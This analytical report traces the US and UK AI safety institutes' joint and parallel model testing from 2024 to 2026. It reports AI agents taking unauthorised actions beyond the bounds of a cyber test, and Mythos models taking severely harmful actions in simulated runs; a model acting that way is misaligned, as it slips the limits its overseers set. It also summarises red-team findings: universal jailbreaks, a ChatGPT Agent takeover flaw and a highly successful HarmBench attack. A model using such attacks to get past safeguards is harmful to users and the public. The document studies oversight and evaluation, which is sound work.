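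As far as the report shows, the transfer also went only one way. None of the attacks in the British results came from the Americans, and nearly all the American test material was already public. The US institute was young and may have had little of its own to share.

### December 2024: OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. In its safety document for the model, OpenAI (2024) mentioned that the two institutes had tested a version of it, but not what they found. Anthropic had done the same in October in its *Model Card Addendum* for the upgraded Sonnet. Thirteen days after the o1 release, the institutes published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, again with a full technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

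The report on OpenAI's model covers three areas instead of four because it contains no safeguard tests. The institutes didn't explain why. The version they tested lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so an attack that worked on it might not have worked on the released version. That seems a good enough reason to leave the tests out, though the institutes may have had a different one.

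The clearest result was in hacking. In the American test, o1 solved 18 of the 40 public tasks (45%), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The o1 model solved every task that any other model had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. Gaining four tasks over the best comparison model and losing none is much better evidence of a real difference than the one lost task was in November, although the standard errors, about eight points each, make this result look almost as uncertain as the Sonnet one.

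The British hacking results are harder to interpret because the report contradicts itself. In its opening summary, o1 scored 46% on apprentice-level tasks, the same as the best comparison model. In the detailed results and the institutes' separate summary, o1 scored 36% and the upgraded Sonnet 46%. The report lists 13 apprentice tasks, and no whole number of tasks out of 13 comes to 36%. The upgraded Sonnet had scored 36% at this level in November, on 14 tasks, so one of the figures may have been carried over from the earlier report. Either way, o1 wasn't clearly better or worse than the upgraded Sonnet at this level.

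On software and AI development, o1 averaged 48% in the American test, against 49% for the best comparison model. The upgraded Sonnet also scored 49%, down from 57% in November, but scores in the two reports are again hard to compare because the Americans had changed the number of attempts and the time limits. They had apparently also dropped a task, since the December averages come from eight tasks, although the text still refers to nine.

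In the British test, o1 scored 50% on software engineering and the upgraded Sonnet scored 67%. Faults in the early version of o1, which had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, may explain part of that gap. Both institutes adjusted their agents to work around these faults. On general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and o1-preview scored 58%.

For biology, the US institute used the same five question sets as before. The model did worse than human experts on four and about as well on the fifth. The institute also tried a new method, rewriting 200 of the multiple-choice questions so that the model had to produce its own answer. Scores generally fell, which suggests that some earlier successes came from eliminating wrong options. The UK institute again withheld its biology findings, and this was announced in the same sentence as in November.

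Results in brackets below are for the best comparison model:

| Area | Upgraded Sonnet, US institute | Upgraded Sonnet, UK institute | o1, US institute | o1, UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 32.5% of 40 public tasks (35%) | 36% of 14 apprentice-level tasks (29%) | 45% of the same 40 tasks (35%) | 36% or 46% of 13 apprentice-level tasks (46%) |
| Biology | Below experts on three of five question sets | Unpublished | Below experts on four of five question sets | Unpublished |
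| Software and AI development | 57% on machine-learning tasks (48%) | 66% on software engineering (64%); 47% on reasoning (35%) | 48% on machine-learning tasks (49%) | 50% on software engineering (67%); 57% on reasoning (58%) |
| Safeguards | Four attacks, each drawing mostly helpful answers | Best attack worked on 97.8% of HarmBench requests within five tries | No tests | No tests |

The o1 tests also involved more of the US government. Hacking experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, read transcripts of the model at work. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the model's abilities might transfer to real operations. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The published results don't describe the hacking experts'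 opinions, which may have been more useful than the scores. The British testers may have seen those opinions, but nothing in the report shows that they did.

### What "joint" meant

In both exercises, each institute had its own team and ran its own tests. In both technical reports, the institutes said they ran "independent tests" while working together on methods and on interpreting the findings. In the summaries, they called the tests "separate but complementary". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel, which is more accurate than "joint".

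The institutes used many of the same methods. They built their agents to the same basic design, with similar tools. They tried their tests on practice tasks and fixed whatever hindered the model before running the full set. They also calculated errors the same way and used a common list of comparison models. Their lists were not identical at first, but by December the British hacking results included o1-preview too.

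The American tests also used some British methods. The US institute rebuilt its hacking and machine-learning tasks to run on Inspect, the UK institute's free toolkit, and described the hacking tasks using British categories of skill. These changes required no secret exchange, and they meant either institute could run the other's tests with little extra work if it received them.

Running different tests let the two institutes cover more in the limited time before a release. Their tasks also had different strengths, since companies may have trained their models on the public American ones, and outsiders can't check the private British ones. But neither institute could catch the other's mistakes. In the November report, they came close to repeating an experiment only once, when both tried the British attack on the upgraded Sonnet with HarmBench requests. Both found that the attack worked, but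 their numbers can't be compared directly because the British counted how often the model complied and the Americans graded how helpful its answers were.

Joint publication shows that the two institutes cooperated closely on the text. The reports share an introduction, a description of methods and a set of disclaimers, and the section on each area opens with a passage in both institutes' names. UK AISI also lists both evaluations among its own publications. Each institute must therefore have seen the other's published results before the public did, and had a chance to object to them. It's less certain how early this happened, since the institutes might have compared results daily during the tests or exchanged drafts afterwards.

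### Withheld from the public, but from the ally?

The UK institute kept its biology findings out of both reports. The reports don't support the conclusion that it also kept them from the Americans, or that the partnership failed on the subject where it mattered most. Publishing a finding makes it available to everyone, including people who would misuse it, while an institute can give it to a few named officials who must protect it. Good reasons for refusing to publish may therefore have no bearing on whether to tell an ally.

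In June 2024, the UK institute gave the US institute test results that it had not yet published. By October, it had also shared a private jailbreak whose wording has never appeared in the reports.

We also can't assume that the biology findings did reach Washington. The institutes wrote that they had worked together on interpreting their findings and made no exception for biology, which is weak evidence that they discussed it. But their statement would still be fair if the British had shared everything else and told their American colleagues only that the biology results were nothing to worry about.

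The UK institute's internal security rules make it unlikely that it routinely sent complete files to its American partner. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a review of the institute's first year, describes how it divided staff into groups with different access to information. Each group had a list of named members, who saw only what they needed for their work. The institute used one code name for each major company and another for each pre-deployment test, to keep information from spreading beyond the testing team. The rules would have allowed it to add a few American specialists to a list, but the review does not mention whether it ever did.

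The UK institute's biology tests may have used sensitive questions, which would have made even a reassuring result awkward to explain in public. Withholding the results therefore does not show that the institute found something frightening. The US tests used public questions about ordinary laboratory work and carried little such risk, so the difference in the tests could entirely explain the difference in what the institutes published. Withholding the biology results both times also had an advantage, because if the UK institute had published reassuring results for Sonnet and then nothing for o1, many readers would have taken the omission as a warning.

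The two reports would have been the same whether the Americans received full transcripts, a table of scores, a spoken summary or nothing. Only the institutes' internal records, or testimony from someone who worked there, could show which it was.

### What the developers heard, and when

The reports give more detail about feedback to the companies. Both institutes gave their initial findings to Anthropic before it released the upgraded Sonnet and to OpenAI before it released o1. They published the results four weeks after the first release and 13 days after the second.

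It isn't clear that either company acted on the findings. Neither report mentions a developer changing anything because of the tests. The institutes also said that their results should not be taken as a judgement on whether a model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested an early version of o1 with known faults, some of which OpenAI may have fixed regardless of the tests.

Time was a problem in both exercises. The reports mention a "limited period" of access but don't give its length. The UK institute said it could not determine the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available. In its review, it estimated that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough tests, in which experts try to draw out dangerous abilities by hand, can take several weeks. Any findings the two institutes shared before these releases were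 probably based on hurried work.

The developers may not have heard everything either. In the same review, the UK institute wrote that it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might concern national security. It also wanted to give companies enough information to fix problems without revealing its full testing methods. If a model gave a British expert information about pathogens that the government considered secret, the expert might therefore have been freer to discuss it with a cleared official in Washington than with the company that built the model.

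## How did the partnership work from 2025 to mid-2026?

The Biden administration, which had signed the memorandum, left office a month after the o1 report came out, and by June 2025 both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. Neither government announced an end to the memorandum. The institutes kept working together, but on a narrower set of risks, and they published far less jointly.

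The British change drew criticism at home. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Fortune (2025) that the government seemed to be signalling that bias and discrimination were no longer a priority, and thought it unclear who would now deal with those harms. The complaint was fair, since the UK institute's founding paper included a commitment to test for effects on society. The change probably helped the partnership, though, because the Trump administration wanted its testers to work on national security, and they would have had less in common with a British team that spent much of its time on bias.

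Although the institutes agreed more closely on what to test, the turn to security also made sharing harder because more of their findings needed protection.

### Joint reports stop

The o1 report was the last that the institutes published together on an unreleased American model, at least until late October 2026. Their next joint assessment of a particular model listed on the blog of AISI, the UK institute, came 19 months later, in July 2026, and covered a Chinese model. The blog lists only the British side's publications, but it includes both joint reports from 2024, so it would probably include any later one.

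Neither institute appears to have explained the change. A lack of testing can't be the reason, because NIST says the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. The joint reports had taken a lot of work, even though they contained no judgement on a model's safety, and a new administration may not have wanted to continue them.

Several kinds of publication took their place. The UK institute began to report on American models without its US counterpart. In November 2025 it described tests of whether three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would act against their users' intentions. In spring 2026 it published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

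The institute also combined results from many models in its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of testing. The report covered chemistry and biology, where the institute had withheld its findings in 2024. According to the UK government, testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system in some way. Combining the results allowed the institute to report on dangerous subjects without revealing how a particular product had performed.

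The US institute published its own assessments of Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, it judged Moonshot AI's model to be the most capable from China as of November 2025, but behind the leading American models. It assessed another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026.

For tests of American safeguards, the public had to rely mostly on the companies.

### The security tests of 2025

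On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the two institutes had attacked their systems. Their accounts contain much more about what happened after a finding than the joint reports of 2024 did, though both companies had an interest in emphasising the repairs.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two institutes working on different problems. The US institute examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and uses websites on a person's behalf. The institute had early access to learn how the system worked. After the system's release in July, the institute attacked it and found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged into.

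At first, the American team believed nobody could exploit the flaws. After further work, it built an attack that succeeded about half the time. It reported the problem to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The British testers started working on protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025 and continued through the two releases, in July and August. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and its internal policies on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and it switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts.

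The two teams met about once a week. The British testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained the filters.

OpenAI did not say how long the repairs took. It also did not claim to have fixed every weakness before releasing GPT-5, so CEPA's statement that the company fixed them all by then goes beyond OpenAI's own account. According to OpenAI, the UK institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably lead to a ban in ordinary use.

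OpenAI's account does not show the two institutes working on the same flaw or either one receiving the other's reports. However, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), the US institute described the research behind both companies' improvements as done "in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". At OpenAI, the partnership may have amounted to little more than two governments testing the company's products in the same summer.

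The Americans also had little time to share the ChatGPT Agent flaws before OpenAI fixed them. After the fix, the details were much safer to share and still useful, because other companies' agents might have had similar weaknesses. It is not known whether the Americans shared the details.

Anthropic's case is different because both institutes attacked the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes repeated tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, before and after deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The company gave the testers design documents, a record of known vulnerabilities, its filters' live scores for each attempt, and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. During critical phases, it was in touch with them every day.

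The testers found several types of weakness, including universal jailbreaks. Anthropic patched one group of flaws. It rebuilt the structure of its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. When it published the account, it was still making improvements based on another recent jailbreak. It gave no repair times here either, and the redesign presumably took much longer than OpenAI's one business day.

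Anthropic credited these findings to "government red-teamers", testers who play the part of attackers, and didn't specify which government they worked for. An American and a British tester may have developed an attack together, or one institute may have found everything on the list. Each institute worked under its own agreement with the company. Still, Anthropic is the more likely place for real joint work, because both teams already had permission to see the safeguards. The AI Security Institute called its collaboration with the Americans and the companies successful, though it would be expected to say so in public.

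### Which models each institute tested before release

Companies and officials have named some of the models that the institutes saw early. Anthropic also lists both institutes among the outside evaluators in its voluntary commitments, without naming any models.

| Model | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | Early access to study the system; attacks came after release | Biological safeguards |
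| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Not specified | Biological safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Not specified | Whether the model acts against its users' intentions |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Not specified | Work with Anthropic before deployment |

The entry for Mythos comes from a British minister's remarks to Parliament on 20 May 2026, which appear in Westminster Brief. The minister didn't describe the tests.

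The American column has gaps because the US institute disclosed less than the British one, not because it lacked access. OpenAI wrote that the US institute had been evaluating its models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology for more than a year, and the total of more than 40 evaluations must include many that nobody has announced. The British institute's early access continued until the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without British pre-release testing, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported.

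### The technology agreement of September 2025

Six days after the companies published their accounts, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit to the UK. The deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, and one of its many items mentions the two institutes.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* says the governments intend to advance the institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". It lists three activities: developing best practices in standards and metrology (the science of measurement), improving understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchanging staff.

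The commitment to staff exchanges is a little firmer than in the published summary of the 2024 memorandum, where the institutes intended only to "explore" them. But the clause includes no joint testing exercise, no intention to share information across the whole range of the institutes' work, and no mention of test results. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claims that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. "Refocuses" is accurate, but it is hard to find anything in the text that strengthens the exchange of findings.

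The deal didn't replace the earlier arrangement. The governments wrote that it created no legal obligations and that they did not intend it to affect their existing agreements. It is debatable whether the non-binding 2024 memorandum counts as an "agreement", but it would be strained to read the new text as cancelling it. The 2024 intention to share information therefore seems to have survived, with the same limits.

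The new technology deal was to take effect alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a wider trade arrangement that the two countries had agreed in May 2025. In mid-December officials confirmed that the United States had suspended the technology deal, and the British side blamed American demands for concessions in unrelated areas of trade, according to Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume, TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported.

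British ministers avoided saying the deal was dead. In February 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the two governments were regularly discussing "resuming work", according to Parallel Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026). In May an MP asked about progress on the ministerial working group that was supposed to oversee the deal. The department replied that ministerial discussions were continuing but did not mention the working group, according to UK Parliament's *Trade Agreements* (2026).

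Kirkwood (2026) wrote in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the revival was only partial by late October. The two sides still disagreed over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% charge on the British revenues of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces.

The suspension had no visible effect on the institutes' work together. Seven months later, with the deal still in doubt, they published a joint assessment of a Chinese model. They had cooperated before the deal existed and apparently didn't need it. The suspension does show how much priority the Trump administration gave AI security, since it was willing to put the subject in a package that it could then halt over taxes and farm products.

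### The company agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the UK institute announced one with Microsoft. The timing was coordinated, but the announcements describe separate testing programmes.

The US institute listed "information-sharing" among the purposes of its agreements, and the intended recipients seem to have been American. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from different agencies who work on AI and national security. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for the tests. The announcement does not mention Britain, unlike NIST's August 2024 announcement of the first company agreements.

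Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* sets out a different work plan with each government. The plan with the Americans is to develop better ways to probe AI systems for unexpected behaviour and misuse, including shared datasets and procedures. The plan with the British is to study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and the safeguards against them, and how chatbots behave with users in sensitive situations. Both plans include work on Microsoft's frontier models, but Microsoft describes no exchange of results between the institutes. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, a notice of three short paragraphs, doesn't mention the American institute.

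The unpublished contracts may still allow the institutes to share findings with each other. But based on the public terms, each institute appears to report to Microsoft and to its own government. Microsoft would then be the only party sure to receive both sets of findings.

The UK institute had expanded its work with one of the other two companies, Google DeepMind, in December 2025 under its own research memorandum. Its list of announcements contains no agreement with the other, xAI. British testers may therefore have had no findings of their own on unreleased xAI models. If so, an American finding about one would have been more valuable to them than a finding about a model they could test themselves, but also harder to share, because xAI would have had no existing relationship with the UK institute under which to consent.

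### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights for anyone to download free by 27 July. The institutes therefore had little time to warn people before copies spread. They published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

They tested only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of their usual evaluations. They tested the American models used for comparison with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so this difference probably did little to distort the comparison.

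One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real vulnerabilities, all from after 2023, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, passing a series of milestones. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Models evidently get credit for partial progress, since Kimi K3 scored 32% without ever reaching the last milestone.

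The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The testers estimate that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

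| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Vulnerabilities taken as far as arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 25% would succeed at most once in about a quarter of ten-attempt trials. The average number of steps completed, which uses more of the evidence from each attempt, also suggests that Kimi K3 was behind those two models.

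The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the best American models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at it. They also concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

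The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of American and Chinese models over time, where a gap of 400 points means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's estimate is less certain than the others because it uses only ExploitBench, while the others combine tests from several areas of hacking.

The joint assessment does not specify which institute did what. The institutes labelled each result as American or British in 2024, but here they refer to themselves throughout as "UK AISI / CAISI". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, identifies "The Last Ones" as one of the UK institute's own test ranges. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 in that study under the same token limit, which matches the joint figure. The charts in the joint assessment carry an American credit, and the 400-point scale also appears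 in the US institute's separate assessment of GLM-5.2 (NIST, 2026). The UK institute therefore most likely contributed the network test, and the US institute the statistical comparison and perhaps ExploitBench.

If so, the British sent their scores to the Americans within a week of the model's release, or gave them the test itself. Either arrangement would be more integrated than the parallel tests of 2024.

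### Are other countries' models easier to share?

Most obstacles to sharing findings don't apply to a model like Kimi K3. Neither institute had signed a confidentiality agreement with Moonshot, as far as anyone knows, and neither had to protect its trade secrets or keep its goodwill. Both institutes could use the model themselves. A poor result would embarrass a Chinese company, and no American or British company would lose sales over it.

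The finding was also welcome in Washington. The Decoder reported that Kratsios had recently accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's model Fable. A joint statement that Kimi K3 still trailed American models supported the administration's view of the race with China. The institutes might not have published so quickly if Kimi K3 had come out ahead.

Publishing still carried some risk. The institutes reported publicly that the best free model for hacking would help with attacks without refusing. Moonshot could not fix copies that people had already downloaded, so a warning about an open-weight model mostly helps defenders, though criminals can read it too. The institutes limited the risk by publishing scores but not the attacks.

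One joint assessment of a Chinese model in 19 months is little evidence that the allies readily pool what they know about a rival's models. The institutes each published their own study of GLM-5.2 in the same month, and the American institute had assessed Kimi K2 Thinking alone the previous November. If cooperation on Chinese models were as easy as the lack of legal obstacles suggests, there should be more joint work on them.

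The institutes did share some findings about American companies. The Kimi K3 assessment contains such findings because its comparison depended on running American models with their safeguards off. Those models were already public, and the written results give averages instead of a score for each company. In the 2025 Anthropic tests, both institutes also worked on safeguards that the company had not yet released.

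Neither the Anthropic tests nor the Kimi K3 assessment required last-minute permission. Anthropic had already given both institutes access, and Moonshot's permission wasn't needed. That suggests a developer's consent may matter more than a model's nationality. An American open-weight model would be a better test of this, because the institutes could examine it without the developer's help, but a bad result would still hurt an American company. As of late October 2026, the UK institute's list contained no joint assessment of such a model.

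## Why were British testers kept from new American models in September 2026?

The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Politico revealed the request on 24 September 2026, more than three weeks after Anthropic released its most powerful model without British testing. On 11 October another newspaper reported that the White House had changed its mind. In 2025 the two institutes had worked most closely where a developer gave both access. By September 2026 developers' willingness to do so depended partly on the White House, which had been taking more control over new models since June.

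### The June export order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, notes that the order encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require it, and states that it does not create a licensing regime. The part that matters for Britain is a voluntary framework, which officials had 60 days to design, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* by Taft, another law firm. Under the framework, the government could examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to "trusted partners", and would help choose those partners.

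The order therefore gave the US government earlier access than its allies. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* objects that the threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot see the criteria.

British testers still had early access to new models when Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its strongest model for general use, on 9 June. In the weeks before the launch, the UK institute, the US government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them had found a universal jailbreak.

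Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related restricted model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Unlike the September request, the order was a binding export control, and its wording covered British officials. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

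The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and that other public models could do the same work. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its description is roughly right, the US government cut off every foreign user over a single narrow jailbreak, of a kind the institutes routinely find.

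The government relaxed the order in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" in late June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says all of them were American. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and access returned the next day. Mythos 5 still went only to a limited group.

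eWeek points out that the UK institute was nevertheless allowed to test Mythos 5. An American-only customer list did not have to exclude British testers, so Anthropic's later restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations does not by itself explain why the institute did not get to test that model.

### Who chose the first users?

In June, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director was also responsible for the September request.

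By mid-July the arrangement looked more permanent. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves, through partner programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the government now had to approve those partner lists.

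The White House denied this. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. That may accurately describe the law, but Anthropic had lost its two newest models for 18 days in June, and a company with that experience would think hard before refusing a request. RUSI had similarly argued that the government can also command what companies offer voluntarily.

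Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the British institute was among the framework's trusted partners, or how long a partner had to wait.

On 4 August the UK institute disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the limits of one of its cyber tests, taking 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. In its coverage of Mythos 5.1, eWeek later mentioned the incident but did not claim that it had led to the institute's exclusion.

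### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the UK institute had not received Mythos 5.1 beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

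Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share one underlying model. Mythos 5.1 lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable 5.1 blocks. Once Fable 5.1 was on sale, British testers could presumably use it like any other customer, but its safeguards would have hidden some of the underlying model's capabilities.

In April the UK institute had found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts. It could have run the same test on Mythos 5.1. Instead, some of the most important evidence about the new model came from its developer, Anthropic, which found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, against roughly 80% with Mythos 5, according to eWeek. That rate is still high, though Anthropic cautioned that the test did not predict behaviour in the real world. The UK institute had tested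 Mythos 5 but had no chance to check Anthropic's comparison before the release.

Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left the institute out. In its announcement, it described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The statement suggests that the government had a say in foreign access to the model after its release, but it doesn't mention testing.

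OpenAI acted differently in the same week. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September. OpenAI rated Astra's hacking capability as "critical", so the model's safety does not explain why the British got access. By early September, either nobody had asked OpenAI to wait, or OpenAI had not complied, or the American testers had finished early enough for the British to test Astra before the launch.

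Europe's experience makes a measure aimed specifically at Britain less likely. The Next Web reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks and did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

### The request becomes public

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request. It cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

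Officials in both governments therefore gave the same basic account, even though one government was imposing the delay on the other, so there is little reason to doubt that the White House made the request. Its terms are much less certain, because neither government appears to have published it. The press accounts don't establish when the White House first asked, which models the request covered, or what would count as a completed American review.

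It is also uncertain whether the request affected the three models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to those models and counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. The link rests on Politico's reporting, and neither company had confirmed it to Kelly by publication. The evidence is stronger for Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request and gave that model as the example, and Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to it.

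### Seventeen days or forty?

Commentators often say the interruption lasted 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) do in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That figure is the time between Politico's report on the request and the Telegraph's report on the reversal. British testers had already missed Mythos 5.1 by then.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
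| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without British testing | 0 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra after British testing | 2 |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI release Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 21 |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | 23 |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | 40 |

Forty days is the better measure of how long the trouble was visible from outside, but it is also inexact. The White House could have made its request in August, and British testers normally see a model before its release, so they would have noticed its absence before 1 September. The administration could also have changed its mind some days before the Telegraph found out. The testers may not have been without access for all 40 days, because the Astra test falls close to the start of the period.

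### The reasons people gave

The senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. A delay has some justification, because a model that is good at hacking can find unknown flaws in the software that runs banks and power stations. The owners need time to repair those flaws before many people have the same tool. The June executive order was meant to organise such repairs.

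The argument is stronger against a wide release than against a test by an allied government. A few dozen British officials using a model on its developer's terms add little to the risk that a criminal gets hold of it. Excluding them has a drawback for the Americans too. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If so, keeping the British out leaves fewer skilled people looking for dangerous behaviour while the developer can still correct it.

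The official also gave a second reason, "because they're American companies", which would justify the same delay even if British testing carried no security risk.

The official said that putting American review first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". British testers saw Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless it only concerned the order of testing. The Americans could have tested each model first and finished early enough for the British to follow. If so, Mythos 5.1 differed because American testing continued past the release date.

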